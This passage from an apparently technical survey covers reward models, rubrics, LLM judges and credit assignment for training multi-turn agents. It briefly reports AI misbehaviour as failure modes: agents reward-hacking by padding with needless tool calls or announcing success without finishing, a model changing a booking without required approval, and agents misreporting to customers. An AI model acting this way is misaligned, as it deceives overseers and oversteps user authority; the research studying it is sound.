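| Current policy | 54.2% | 56.6% (REFUEL) |

Each change added about 2.5 points. With 500 test prompts, the standard error of a single win rate is about 2 points, so either gap alone is weak evidence. However, both changes also helped when Gao and colleagues made them with two other training algorithms.

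The versions differed more as conversations went on. The version trained on last replies, with histories from the dataset, fell from a 60.0% win rate at the first turn to 48.4% at the fifth, while REFUEL rose from 55.2% to 58.6%. The 70-billion-parameter model was far ahead at the first turn, with 70.4%, but fell to 55.4% by the fifth, behind REFUEL.

In another experiment, the user's questions came from a dataset and didn't depend on the model's answers. On one of the two datasets, REFUEL won 79.6% of comparisons with the original model. A model trained by looking ahead from histories in the dataset won only 34.4%, much less than one trained on the last reply alone. Looking ahead can therefore make a model worse when it didn't generate the histories itself.

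### Which pairs a reward model should learn from

REFUEL needs a reward model that can compare complete conversations, and that ability depends on the pairs used to train it. In *INTERMT*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of building these pairs. Their dataset contains conversations with both text and images, built from 15,604 opening questions. People judged individual turns on four criteria, such as whether the text matched the images, and whole conversations on five, such as whether the model remembered earlier requests.

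- A prefix preference compares two replies to exactly the same history. The conversations are identical until the last reply.
- A chain preference compares two complete conversations that share only their opening question. Any later message can differ.

Turn-level and conversation-level preference models both use the Bradley-Terry loss. Chen, Hong and colleagues found that modelling turn-level preferences captured human judgements better, while modelling whole-conversation preferences often missed finer distinctions. This is probably because a turn-level pair isolates one difference, whereas a pair of whole conversations may contain dozens but still provides only one label. However, models trained on conversation-level preferences predicted turn-level preferences better than models trained on turn-level preferences predicted conversation-level ones.

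Chen, Hong and colleagues also varied the number of turns in the training data for turn-level judges, keeping the amount of data and computation equal. Judges trained on more of the early turns predicted preferences about later turns more accurately, but the benefit shrank for turns further ahead. They attribute this partly to early turns losing relevance and partly to users' aims changing. The experiment did not test whether the advantage of prefix pairs over chain pairs changes with length.

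These findings are compatible with the Education Dialogue results because Chen, Hong and colleagues measured how well a model predicts people's judgements, while Shani and colleagues measured how good the conversations were after training. A model that predicts turn-level judgements accurately can still train a short-sighted policy, as in the cover-letter example.

### Building pairs that differ at every turn

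In December 2025, Li and colleagues tried to fill a gap in public data, where the two conversations in a pair mostly differ only in the last turn. The gap matters because a reward model can read a complete conversation without learning to score all of it. Suppose that its score has two parts:

R(conversation) = g(history) + q(last reply, given the history)

When both conversations in a pair have the same history, g(history) adds the same amount to both scores and cancels out of the Bradley-Terry formula. Comparing the scores of conversations with different histories may then be meaningless.

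Li and colleagues' method, MUSIC, creates pairs that differ over several turns without any human labelling:

1. Take the first few turns of a conversation from an existing dataset and make two copies.
2. In each copy, have a language model write the user's next message.
3. In the good copy, have the assistant model answer that message normally.
4. In the bad copy, have the assistant invent a related but different request and answer that one well.
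5. Add the user's original message and the assistant's answer to each copy, leaving out the invented request.
6. Repeat for up to five turns, then label the good copy as preferred.

For example, suppose a user asks for a quick vegetarian dinner. In the bad copy, the assistant invents a request for a quick chicken dinner and answers that request with a sensible recipe. The final record contains only the vegetarian request and the chicken recipe.

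Li and colleagues combined about 31,000 of these pairs with about 73,000 from Skywork, an existing preference dataset. They fine-tuned one copy of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on the combined data and another on the Skywork pairs alone.

They then used best-of-N selection to test how well each reward model could guide a conversation. At each of three turns, an assistant wrote two, four or eight candidate replies, and the conversation continued from the one the reward model scored highest. A judge compared the finished conversations in both orders, to cancel any preference for one position. It consistently preferred conversations guided by the MUSIC-trained model, and the gap generally grew with the number of candidates. On RewardBench, a mostly single-turn test, accuracy rose from 85.7% to 87.2%, with the largest gain in reasoning, from 78.6% to 82.5%.

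Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote both sides of the synthetic conversations, played the user in the test and judged the results. The reward model may therefore have learned to favour conversations that Gemini rates highly, which may not be the ones people prefer. Chen, Hong and colleagues found that five leading models from early 2025 matched people's choices between whole conversations only 51% to 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The conversations in that study included images, so agreement may be higher for text alone.

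The test also doesn't show whether MUSIC solved the problem with histories. At every turn, the reward model chose between replies to the same history, so g(history) cancelled out again. The synthetic pairs don't force a model to learn from earlier turns either. Because the bad copy gets a poor answer at every turn, a model could usually identify it from the last answer alone. A stricter dataset would include conversations that end equally well but differ in quality earlier.

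### One preference fits many turn rewards

Even a perfect comparison of two conversations doesn't reveal which turn made the difference. Take the cover-letter example again. In conversation A, the assistant asks about the job and then writes a tailored letter. In conversation B, it writes a generic letter and then revises it. If raters prefer A 73% of the time, a Bradley-Terry model gives A a total score 1 point higher. Any of these rewards would fit:

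| Explanation | A's lead at turn 1 | A's lead at turn 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question made the difference | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The final letter made the difference | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both helped equally | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| The question annoyed the user, but the letter more than made up for it | −1 | 2 | 1 |

More comparisons of complete conversations would not determine how the reward is divided between turns. If we subtract 2 from the reward at turn 1 and add 2 at turn 2 in every conversation that begins with the question, all the totals stay the same, and so do the predicted preferences.

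If the policy maximises the undiscounted total, all four explanations lead to the same best policy. They differ when later rewards are discounted. With a discount factor of 0.5, A's lead is 1 under the first explanation and 0 under the last. If each turn is trained separately, the last explanation even penalises asking the question. MTPO and REFUEL leave the reward at the end of the conversation and estimate how each reply changes it, so they don't require a choice between the explanations. Dividing the score among the turns requires further evidence or assumptions about what each turn contributed.

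## Scoring finished tasks with checks, rubrics and model judges

To train an agent on long tasks, a developer needs an outcome reward for every attempt, and there are usually far more attempts than people could read. The reward can come from three sources. A program can inspect what the agent left behind, for example by querying a database or running tests on repaired code. A judge can mark the result against a rubric, a written list of criteria. A judge or a trained reward model can read the whole trajectory and rate how well the task went. Developers often combine these sources because each misses different mistakes.

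### Checking the final state

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of an agent that handles hotel bookings. A traveller asks for a quiet room. The agent looks up the booking and replies that it has added the request, but the booking's special-requests field is still empty. A grader that read only the reply might pass this attempt. ThinkingBox, a test system that Microsoft released in 2026, inspects the records instead. An attempt runs as follows:

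1. The system loads a fixed set of records, including the booking and an open support ticket.
2. The agent talks to a simulated user, who gives the booking reference and the room preference only when the agent asks.
3. The agent reads and changes records through a fixed set of tools.
4. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the required final state.
5. The system deletes the session, so the next attempt starts from the same records.

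Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, define the reward as the product of all the checks for a task:

R = c_1 × c_2 × … × c_m

Each c is 1 if the check passes and 0 if it fails, so one failed check makes the whole reward 0. The agent can take any route to the required state, such as reading the support ticket first or retrying a failed lookup. A test for one fixed sequence of tool calls would reject these valid solutions.

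Comparing the whole database also catches changes that nobody asked for. Li, Ko and colleagues analysed 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models. In 81% of them, the agent had changed at least one record and ended the conversation normally, so a grader that checked only for those two things would have passed them. About 43% of the failures included an unintended change, and 25% lacked a required one.

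Li, Ko and colleagues then used the same check to train the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B. They chose 187 training tasks, none among the 507 in their test. They first had the model attempt each candidate task several times and discarded those it seemed to solve less than 8% or at least 90% of the time. Tasks at either extreme mostly produce groups of attempts with identical rewards, which give GRPO no signal.

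Kundu and Milletari (2026), in *The check that catches agent failures can also train them*, report that training raised the model's average success rate on the test from 51.7% to 60.8%. The number of tasks it passed in all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107 after 50 training steps. In one of these tasks, a traveller wants to move a $1,450 booking from a suite to a deluxe room, which requires a manager's approval. The original model made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts, while the trained model left the booking and payments untouched in all 20.

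The original model had already solved 453 of the 507 tasks at least once in 20 attempts. Much of the room for improvement therefore lay in solving tasks reliably rather than occasionally, a situation that favours outcome rewards.

State checks miss anything that leaves no trace in the records. For 477 of the 507 tasks, the reward does not depend on the agent's final message, so an agent that makes the right change but tells the customer something false can still pass. The other 30 tasks add a narrow question for a judge, such as whether the reply explains that a quiet room is subject to availability. Each task also has only one correct final state. Li, Ko and colleagues excluded requests with several defensible resolutions, although such requests are common in real work. Tests on repaired code have a similar limit, since they can reveal only the faults they trigger.

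Technical failures need separate treatment too. Li, Ko and colleagues count system errors as failed attempts in their test results, while Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation* describes a version of ThinkingBox that reports infrastructure failures separately. Separate reporting is safer for training, because a zero for a crashed server would discourage whatever the agent happened to do before the crash.

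Even when a check is correct, an agent can learn the wrong behaviour if its training environment is too simple. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026), which describes training in a simulated customer-support operation, suggests that agents trained in simplified environments may learn shortcuts that work only there.

### Writing and adding up a rubric

A research report has no single correct final state, so a program can check little beyond its length and format. A rubric divides its quality into questions that a judge can answer. "Analyses the costs well" leaves the standard to the judge, whereas "compares the costs of buying and running both kinds of bus over 12 years" describes something the judge can look for. The designer gives each criterion a weight according to its importance. A common way to combine them is:

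score = (w_1 c_1 + w_2 c_2 + … + w_n c_n) / (sum of the positive weights)

Here c is 1 if the description fits the report and 0 if it doesn't. Criteria that describe faults have negative weights. In this invented example, a town council has asked whether it should replace its diesel buses with electric ones:

| Criterion | Weight | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the costs of buying and running both kinds of bus over 12 years | 4 | Yes | Yes |
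| Makes a recommendation that follows from the evidence | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Uses results from at least two towns with similar winters | 2 | Yes | No |
| Identifies the largest uncertainty in the estimate | 1 | No | No |
| Cites a source that does not support the claim | −1 | Yes | No |
| Score | | 8/10 = 0.8 | 7/10 = 0.7 |

Report A wins despite its false citation. If the council prefers the report with sound evidence, the penalty is too small. With a weight of −3, Report A would score 0.6 and lose. The designer could also give any report with a false citation a score of 0, so that no other merit could make up for it.

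If the designer multiplied the positive criteria together, as ThinkingBox does with its checks, both reports would score 0, because neither identifies the largest uncertainty. A weighted sum gives partial credit, so the policy can improve before it can write a perfect report. But the policy may earn the easy points and never learn to meet the hardest criterion, even if a report that fails that criterion is of little use.

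In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) combine graded scores with strict limits in their rubrics for tool-using agents. Judges score each trajectory from 1 to 5. On planning tasks, a 5 requires the agent to complete every part of the request with the right tools and no needless repetition. One or two redundant calls reduce the score to 4, and missing parts or wrong tools reduce it to 2. If the agent invents a fact and attributes it to a tool, the score is 1 regardless of the rest.

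Their rubric for dangerous requests bases the score on the worst moment in the trajectory, so twenty helpful turns can't make up for a harmful one. Wang, Hu and colleagues collect three scores per trajectory and use the median to reduce the effect of a single judge's mistakes. They add another review when the scores differ by two points or more.

A judge applying these rubrics may need to see more than the finished product. If it reads only the bus report, it can see that a figure has a citation, but it needs the agent's search results to tell whether the figure came from that source. Even with the full record, the judge gives no credit for qualities that the rubric doesn't list.

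### How accurately models read whole trajectories

Wang, Hu and colleagues used their rubrics to build Plan-RewardBench, a test with 1,171 pairs of agent trajectories. A judge or reward model has to identify the better trajectory in each pair. Trajectories have between 2 and 64 turns and cover four kinds of situation:

- The user makes a dangerous request that the agent should refuse.
- The available tools are irrelevant or can't do what the user wants.
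- The agent has to plan and carry out several steps.
- A tool fails, and the agent has to recover.

Language models supplied the reference answers, and two people independently compared 291 of the pairs. Wang, Hu and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa ranged from 0.71 on planning to 0.86 on dangerous requests, so people who follow the rubrics usually reach the same decision.

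The models did worse. The best judge, Alibaba's Qwen-Plus, averaged 70.0% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A 70-billion-parameter reward model that gives each trajectory a single score averaged 69.2%. Accuracy varied widely between situations. OpenAI's GPT-5 chose correctly on 84.8% of the dangerous requests but on only 45.8% of the hardest multi-turn planning tasks.

Wang, Hu and colleagues found several recurring biases:

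- **Needless tool calls.** When a direct answer was enough, judges often preferred an agent that called irrelevant tools anyway.
- **Pointless retries.** Judges tended to reward an agent for trying again after an error, even if it repeated exactly the same failed call.
- **Outdated instructions.** When the user changed the request partway through, weaker judges often favoured an agent that completed the original plan.
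- **Late violations.** After a long run of helpful turns, judges often failed to penalise a harmful final step.

A policy trained on such judgements could earn more reward by padding its work with useless tool calls, a form of reward hacking.

*MemoryRewardBench* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence on how much judges' choices depend on the course of a task. It covers models that read long material in pieces and keep running notes. The judge is given the material, two sets of notes and the results they led to, then picks the better attempt. The test has 2,400 pairs, with 8,000 to 128,000 tokens of material. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 74.8% overall and 68.3% on multi-turn dialogue.

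When only one attempt had a correct result, the judges tended to choose it regardless of order. When both results were correct and only the quality of the notes differed, they tended to favour whichever attempt they saw first. Judges that seem to evaluate a whole trajectory may therefore rely heavily on its ending, which is a problem for models that score intermediate steps. Running each comparison in both orders cancels the preference for the first attempt, but it doesn't help a judge recognise better notes.

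On long writing tasks, judges became more accurate as their instructions included more of the requirements, but accuracy peaked at about a quarter of them. A judge may therefore apply a long rubric more reliably if it answers a few questions at a time, although Tang and colleagues did not test this.

### Longer is not always harder

*LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reports the most discouraging results on length. It tested four models on comparing two answers to a question about a text. When the text was under 1,000 tokens, most did well, and one was almost always right about single documents. At 4,000 tokens, all four fell below 50% accuracy, and none recovered consistently at any length up to 128,000 tokens.

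The models often ignored the required answer format or gave an explanation that contradicted their choice, and these errors had little to do with judging quality. Format failures help explain why accuracy fell well below chance, and to 0% for one model at the greatest length.

A broader test in the same paper had different results. The table shows how accurately models chose between two answers, including one model before and after Tang and colleagues trained it to judge long texts.

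| Model | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.9% | 44.5% | 45.7% | 36.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 61.4% | 59.6% | 69.8% | 80.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.9% | 57.5% | 64.7% | 80.9% |
| Qwen3 8B, before training | 53.9% | 34.9% | 44.8% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3 8B, after training | 60.3% | 55.5% | 64.7% | 87.0% |

Llama 3.3 scored 74.9% at 4,000 tokens in this experiment, although it was one of the four models below 50% at that length in the first. Qwen2.5 and Gemini were most accurate on the longest texts. Near-chance accuracy beyond 4,000 tokens is therefore not a general limit of reward models. The longest comparisons may have been easier in other ways, so the rise in accuracy doesn't show that length itself helps.

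The training method for Qwen3 8B also addresses how to get reliable labels for long texts. Tang and colleagues first picked out the passages needed to judge the answers and had a strong model compare the answers using only those passages. They then trained Qwen3 8B to reach the same judgement from the full text. A second stage trained it to give explanations that matched its choices.

*LongRM* concerns answers about long texts. The results for agents' trajectories in Plan-RewardBench follow another pattern:

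| Turns | Model judges | Reward models that give a single score |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 60.2% | 56.8% |
| 6–15 | 62.5% | 58.0% |
| 16–20 | 71.8% | 64.8% |
| 21–30 | 64.2% | 57.8% |
| 31 or more | 65.8% | 52.0% |

Accuracy peaked at 16 to 20 turns. Task type probably explains part of the lower accuracy on short conversations. Conversations in which tools are irrelevant or unavailable average only 2.2 turns, and judges' bias towards needless tool calls leads to errors in them. Beyond 30 turns, judges did much better than single-score reward models, which were close to chance.

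Length looks more harmful when the same test's results are grouped by token count. Accuracy was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens but dropped sharply beyond 32,000, where several models did worse than chance. However, no single trajectory in the test reaches 30,000 tokens. When a judge compares pairs, its input can exceed 32,000 tokens only if both trajectories are long, so that group is probably small.

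In *MemoryRewardBench*, most judges stayed above 50% up to 64,000 tokens, but Llama 3.3 again did much worse at 64,000 and 128,000. Newer models generally did better than older ones of similar size. For example, Qwen3 8B averaged 57.3%, compared with 38.2% for Qwen2.5 7B. Most of the judges in these three tests date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may well judge long trajectories more accurately.

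### From accurate judging to better agents

A judge that is right 70% of the time on difficult pairs can still be useful. In a separate test of tool use, Wang, Hu and colleagues had an agent attempt each task four times and had different judges choose one attempt. Choosing at random gave a score of 49.3, choosing with Qwen-Plus gave 55.1, and always choosing the best attempt would have given 61.5. Qwen-Plus thus achieved about half of the possible improvement over random choice.

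Training demands more of a judge than evaluation does, because the judge's mistakes change what the policy does next. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured this on agents that operate Android phones. They first built MobileJudgeBench, which contains 931 trajectories from 59 apps. Two to four people labelled each trajectory a success or a failure. The labellers agreed 88.4% of the time on average and resolved their disagreements by discussion.

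Wang, Gu and colleagues tested six judging methods, each with five models. Accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%, well above the scores on Plan-RewardBench, but the two tests measure different abilities. The phone-task judges had to decide whether an ordinary attempt had succeeded, whereas many Plan-RewardBench pairs contain a flawed trajectory that closely resembles a good one.

The most accurate judge, also one of the simplest, read the task, the agent's actions and 48 small screenshots spread across the trajectory. With OpenAI's GPT-5-mini as the judge, this method reached 90.8% accuracy, compared with 83.8% when the judge saw only the last screenshot. Dividing the same total number of pixels among 192 smaller screenshots reduced accuracy to 86.7%, so more screenshots helped only while the images remained clear enough.

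They then trained four copies of a 7-billion-parameter agent with GRPO, changing only the source of the reward. A program that checked the phone's state rewarded one copy, and the simple judging method rewarded the other three, using a different model for each. The error counts below follow from the accuracy, precision and recall that Wang, Gu and colleagues report for 205 human-labelled trajectories, 78 of them successes. A false pass is a failed trajectory that receives a pass, and a false failure is a successful trajectory that receives a fail.

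| Reward source | Accuracy | False passes | False failures | Agent's best success rate, easy tasks | Agent's success rate, all 116 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-checking program | 94.6% | 1 | 10 | 54.6% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 11 | 5 | 45.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 4 | 19 | 42.6% | 27.9% |
| Qwen | 88.8% | 18 | 5 | 39.9% | 26.4% |

More accurate rewards produced better agents. However, the program's lead is partly due to the comparison itself, because the same program measured the final success rates. An agent trained with it could benefit from any mistakes the program made in both training and evaluation. Among the three model judges, the most accurate still produced the best agent, but three judges in a single environment are weak evidence for a general rule.

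The program's verdict differed from the human verdict on 11 of the 205 trajectories, so state checks are not error-free. In ten of those cases, the program rejected an attempt that people accepted.

### Why false passes and false failures do different harm

GPT-5.2 and Qwen each misjudged 23 of the 205 trajectories. Most of GPT-5.2's errors were successes it rejected, while most of Qwen's were failures it accepted. The effect of such errors depends on whether they are random or systematic.

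Suppose a judge fails a share f of real successes and passes a share g of real failures, at random. If a way of doing the task succeeds with probability p, its average reward is:

average reward = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)g = g + (1 − f − g)p

When f and g are both 10%, a method that succeeds 20% of the time scores 0.26 on average, and one that succeeds 60% of the time scores 0.58. The better method still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from 0.40 to 0.32. Both kinds of random error shrink the gap equally.

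False passes are a bigger problem when real successes are rare. If 50 of 1,000 attempts at a difficult task succeed, then at the error rates in the table, Qwen would pass about 47 of the successes and 135 of the failures, so 74% of the rewarded attempts would be failures. GPT-5.2 would pass about 38 successes and 30 failures, so 44% of the rewarded attempts would be failures. Better methods would still earn a higher average reward, but training would take more attempts to distinguish that difference from noise.

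The same difference appears within a single GRPO group. If all eight attempts fail and the judge wrongly passes one, that attempt gets an advantage of 0.875 and training makes it more likely. If one attempt succeeds and the judge wrongly fails it, all eight rewards are 0 and the group provides no signal. But if two attempts succeed and the judge passes only one, the other gets an advantage of −0.125, so training discourages a correct solution.

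Errors that follow a pattern are worse than random ones, because the policy can learn the pattern. If a judge always passes an agent that opens the right screen and announces success, the agent can earn full reward without finishing the task, and each update makes this behaviour more common. A judge that always fails one valid method is less harmful, because it doesn't reward failure and the policy can still learn another method that the judge accepts.

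Wang, Gu and colleagues examined trajectories that at least four of the five existing judging methods got wrong, and found that the errors differed by judge model. With GPT-5-mini, 30 of the 48 errors were false failures, often because the judge relied too much on the last screenshot and missed that the agent had completed the task earlier. With Qwen, 71 of the 78 errors were false passes, typically because the judge overlooked a condition, such as finding the nearest car park, or accepted a partly finished task.

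The training runs weakly support the view that false passes do more damage, since GPT-5.2 produced a better agent than Qwen did at the same accuracy. Its agent led by 2.7 percentage points on easy tasks when each agent was measured at its best point in training, but the two tied on the full set of tasks at the end of training.

A developer who combines judges can choose which error to reduce by changing how many votes a pass requires. When Wang, Gu and colleagues ran all six methods with GPT-5-mini and required at least three votes for success, 90.0% of the passed trajectories were real successes, and 93.3% of real successes passed. Requiring five votes raised the first figure to 95.1% but lowered the second to 67.4%. The stricter rule may suit training when the policy already succeeds often. On a task where it rarely succeeds, rejecting a third of its successes could leave many groups of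 attempts with no reward.

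## What it means to give one turn credit for an outcome

Informally, the credit for a turn is how much difference its action made to the outcome. According to *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), researchers have broadly agreed on this idea since the computer scientist Marvin Minsky raised the problem in 1961, but they measure it with many quantities. These quantities can assign different credit to the same turn, so it matters which one a training method is designed to estimate.

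### The same advantage for every turn

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes basic GRPO as giving every turn of an attempt the same advantage. Suppose an agent makes four attempts to repair a program and gets rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, for a mean of 0.5.

| Attempt | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Reward | Advantage of every turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Runs the failing test | Opens an unrelated file | Fixes the right function | 1 | +0.5 |
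| 2 | Runs the failing test | Edits the wrong function | Reports that it has finished | 0 | −0.5 |
| 3 | Guesses an edit | Undoes the edit | Gives up | 0 | −0.5 |
| 4 | Guesses an edit | Runs the failing test | Fixes the right function | 1 | +0.5 |

Running the test was a sound first step in attempt 2, but it gets the same penalty as the wrong edit. In attempt 1, opening an unrelated file gets as much credit as the fix. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes both problems in search agents, where failed attempts can contain useful searches and successful ones can contain redundant searches.

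Over many attempts, these errors tend to cancel out. Suppose the agent succeeds 60% of the time when it starts by running the test and 40% of the time when it starts by guessing, and it chooses each opening half the time. Its overall success rate is 50%. If that rate is the baseline, an attempt that starts with the test has an advantage of +0.5 in 60% of cases and −0.5 in the other 40%. The average is +0.1, which is the true advantage of running the test. But each signal is five times as large as that average, and 40% of them have the wrong sign. It takes about 96 attempts with this opening to bring the standard error down to half of that advantage.

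In later turns, even a good action can get a negative signal on average. After a bad edit, the chance of success may be only 10%. A recovery that raises it to 30% still gets an average signal of 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. Training still favours the recovery, because the alternatives get even lower signals on average and the probabilities of all actions must add up to 1. The average update is therefore right, but individual updates are very noisy.

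Zhang describes an "echo trap" in experiments with RAGEN, a system for training agents. Agents trained with only outcome rewards settled into repeating the same actions, apparently because the signal was too noisy to distinguish productive steps from redundant ones. Zhang treats this as evidence of one way training can fail, not as a general law about long tasks.

### Credit as a change in the chance of success

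Another approach gives each turn the change in value, which here means the change in the chance of success. Suppose we knew this chance after every turn of attempt 2:

| Turn | Chance of success afterwards | Change | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | | |
| 1. Runs the failing test | 0.6 | +0.1 | −0.5 |
| 2. Edits the wrong function | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3. Reports that it has finished | 0 | −0.1 | −0.5 |

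The wrong edit now takes most of the penalty, and running the test earns a small reward. The changes add up to −0.5, because the values in the middle cancel:

(V_1 − V_0) + (V_2 − V_1) + (V_3 − V_2) = V_3 − V_0 = 0 − 0.5

After the last turn, the value equals the outcome, so the changes in value always add up to the outcome minus the starting value. An agent can't increase this total just by adding turns. Opening an irrelevant file doesn't change the chance of success, so it receives no credit. A detour that lowers the chance by 0.2 and then restores it receives −0.2 and then +0.2.

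In practice, a developer has to estimate these chances, for example from extra rollouts or with a learned model. Even exact chances, however, would mix the policy's choices with luck. Pan and Schökopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, give the example of two people who each pick lottery numbers. Only one wins, but the winner's choice was no better than the loser's. When the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting, their method splits each change in value like this:

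V(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t) = [Q(s_t, a_t) − V(s_t)] + [V(s_(t+1)) − Q(s_t, a_t)]

The first bracket is the advantage of the action, which they call skill. The second is luck, meaning how much better or worse the next state is than the action leads to on average.

Suppose the chance of success in another attempt is also 0.6 after turn 1. At turn 2, the agent installs a missing library. Nine times in ten this works and the chance rises to 0.7, but one time in ten the download corrupts other files and the chance falls to 0.1. The average chance after installing the library is 0.64, up from 0.6, so the action has an advantage of +0.04. If the download goes wrong, luck contributes −0.54 and the total change is −0.5, the same as for the wrong edit in attempt 2. A method that scores the turn only by this change would penalise a good decision.

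Luck averages out if the agent takes the same action in the same state many times, but a long task rarely repeats a state. *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) reduces the effect of luck by predicting what would have happened if the agent had acted differently under the same random events. If the download server was broken and every alternative action also needed it, all of them would have failed too, so the comparison wouldn't count the failure against the agent.

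### A causal definition

Zhang defines credit directly as a difference between two expected outcomes. In slightly simplified notation:

credit = E[R | state z, take action a, then ρ] − E[R | state z, take action a′ drawn from q, then ρ]

Here R is the outcome reward and a is the agent's action. The state z is everything present just before the turn that can affect the outcome, including files and server records that the agent hasn't seen. The distribution q is over the reference actions that a is compared with. The symbol ρ covers everything that follows the action, including which policy continues, when the attempt ends, how the outcome is scored and how chance events are handled.

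Without a reference action, credit has no definite value. With the success rates from the program example, and assuming that giving up always fails, the two openings have these credits:

| Reference action | Credit for running the test | Credit for guessing an edit |
|---|---|---|
| Run the test | 0 | −0.2 |
| Guess an edit | +0.2 | 0 |
| The policy's usual mix of the two | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Give up | +0.6 | +0.4 |

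The credit for guessing can be positive, negative or zero, depending on which action it is compared with. If it is compared with the policy's usual mix of actions, and the same policy continues afterwards, the credit equals the advantage. Credit also depends on which policy chooses the later actions. For example, if the agent ignored the test's output and succeeded 40% of the time whether it began by testing or guessing, running the test would have no credit over guessing.

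The choice of reference also must not depend on the agent's action. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows that breaking this rule can reverse the direction of training. Suppose a method compares running the test with another opening that also succeeds 60% of the time, but compares guessing with giving up. Running the test then gets a credit of 0 and guessing gets +0.4, so training favours guessing, the worse opening. If the reference depends only on what came before the turn, it shifts the signals for all actions equally and leaves the average update unchanged.

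Unlike changes in value, these comparisons may not have a meaningful sum across turns. Suppose an agent looks up a price in two catalogues, and either lookup would have been enough. Replacing either one with a useless action doesn't change the outcome, so each gets zero credit, although the agent needed at least one of them. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) handles such cases with Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages a step's contribution over all the orders in which the steps could be added. If the task fails without a price and succeeds with one, each lookup gets half the credit.

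### When credit can be measured

Zhang proves two results about this definition. The first gives an unbiased estimate of the credit. An experimenter restores the exact state before a turn in two copies, runs the agent's action in one and a reference action in the other, and lets both continue under the same ρ. The difference between the two outcomes is the estimate, but it can be very noisy. Comparing the test with the guess this way would take about 48 independent pairs to reduce the standard error to 0.1, half of the 0.2 difference.

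REFUEL could return to an earlier turn by resending the messages, because its simulated user had no other memory. Restoring a coding agent's state also requires undoing the edits it has made to its files since that turn. Zhang adds that even the language model may not be in exactly the same internal state after rereading the text, and recommends running identical branches several times to measure how much they differ.

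Zhang's second result is that logs containing only the text, the action and the outcome can be consistent both with the action having helped and with it having hurt. The proof uses an abstract hidden variable, which the following invented case makes concrete.

A company has equal numbers of old and new customer accounts, and two tools for updating them. Staff see a coloured marker on each account and always choose the matching tool. The log leaves out the marker. It shows identical requests, with each tool used half the time and every update succeeding. Two quite different situations would produce this log:

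| | New account, new tool | New account, old tool | Old account, new tool | Old account, old tool | Average credit for the new tool over the old |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appears in the log | Yes | No | No | Yes | |
| New tool works on every account | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | +0.5 |
| Old tool works on every account | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds | −0.5 |

More log entries wouldn't help, because staff never choose the combinations that would distinguish the two situations. Restoring one account of each kind and trying the other tool would settle the question. Logs are enough only if both actions occur in comparable situations and nothing outside the recorded state influences both the choice and the outcome.

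A policy that learns from its own rollouts is partly protected from this problem. It chooses each action using the text in its context and a random draw, so the choice doesn't depend on a marker outside that context. Comparing actions fairly still requires several rollouts that reach the same point, and these become rare after the first few turns.

Many methods rely on weaker evidence, such as a language model's guess about how the task would have gone after a different action. Zhang accepts that such guesses can be useful for training, but doesn't count them as measurements of credit unless someone has checked them against real alternatives. A judge can't tell from the outcome alone whether an action caused it or was merely lucky.

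### Plausible, useful and blameworthy turns

A turn can look sensible and have no effect, as when an agent checks an answer that was already correct. A turn can also be useful but deserve no more credit than an alternative, as Meng and colleagues point out for two equally useful searches. The 2023 survey describes a task in which the first move alone decides the result. After a good first move, every later action is optimal, but none of them contributes to the success.

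Blame also depends on what the agent could have known. Suppose an agent follows a tool's official instructions, but they are out of date and the command deletes a customer's draft. The command has negative credit in that state, although it was the best choice given the available information. Zhang calls this an information gap rather than a decision error, and notes that most current methods don't distinguish the two. If the instructions are usually right, training should still encourage the agent to follow them, because the agent can't tell in advance which ones are wrong.

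People assigning blame often start at the step where the failure became visible. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) notes that this is not necessarily the step that most strongly determined the outcome. In attempt 2, the failure became final when the agent reported that it had finished, but the edit before that caused most of the damage.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tests a claim about which step was decisive by changing that step and rerunning the attempt from there. It does not ask people to label the decisive step, because such labels are open to dispute. It cites a finding that, on existing tests, always naming the last step matches the labels in 67% to 96% of cases. Its own test uses 62 failed attempts in a simulated online shop, averaging 66 steps each. A model picks one step and a replacement action. The environment returns to the state before that step, and the original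 agent continues five times from the new action. The score is the resulting success rate minus the success rate when the agent's original action is replayed in the same way. Subtracting this baseline removes successes that would have come from a second try alone.

The best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, so changing one action often made a long attempt succeed. Forcing a strong model to replace the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points. But a successful repair doesn't identify the original cause of a failure, because an agent that misreads a policy at step 5 might recover if it rereads the policy at step 40.

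### Where an episode ends

Every definition of credit so far assumes that an attempt has a clear end. But agents in everyday use often work through one task after another, keeping their files and conversation history. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) tested this setting in sessions of up to 20 phone-assistant tasks or up to 40 software repairs.

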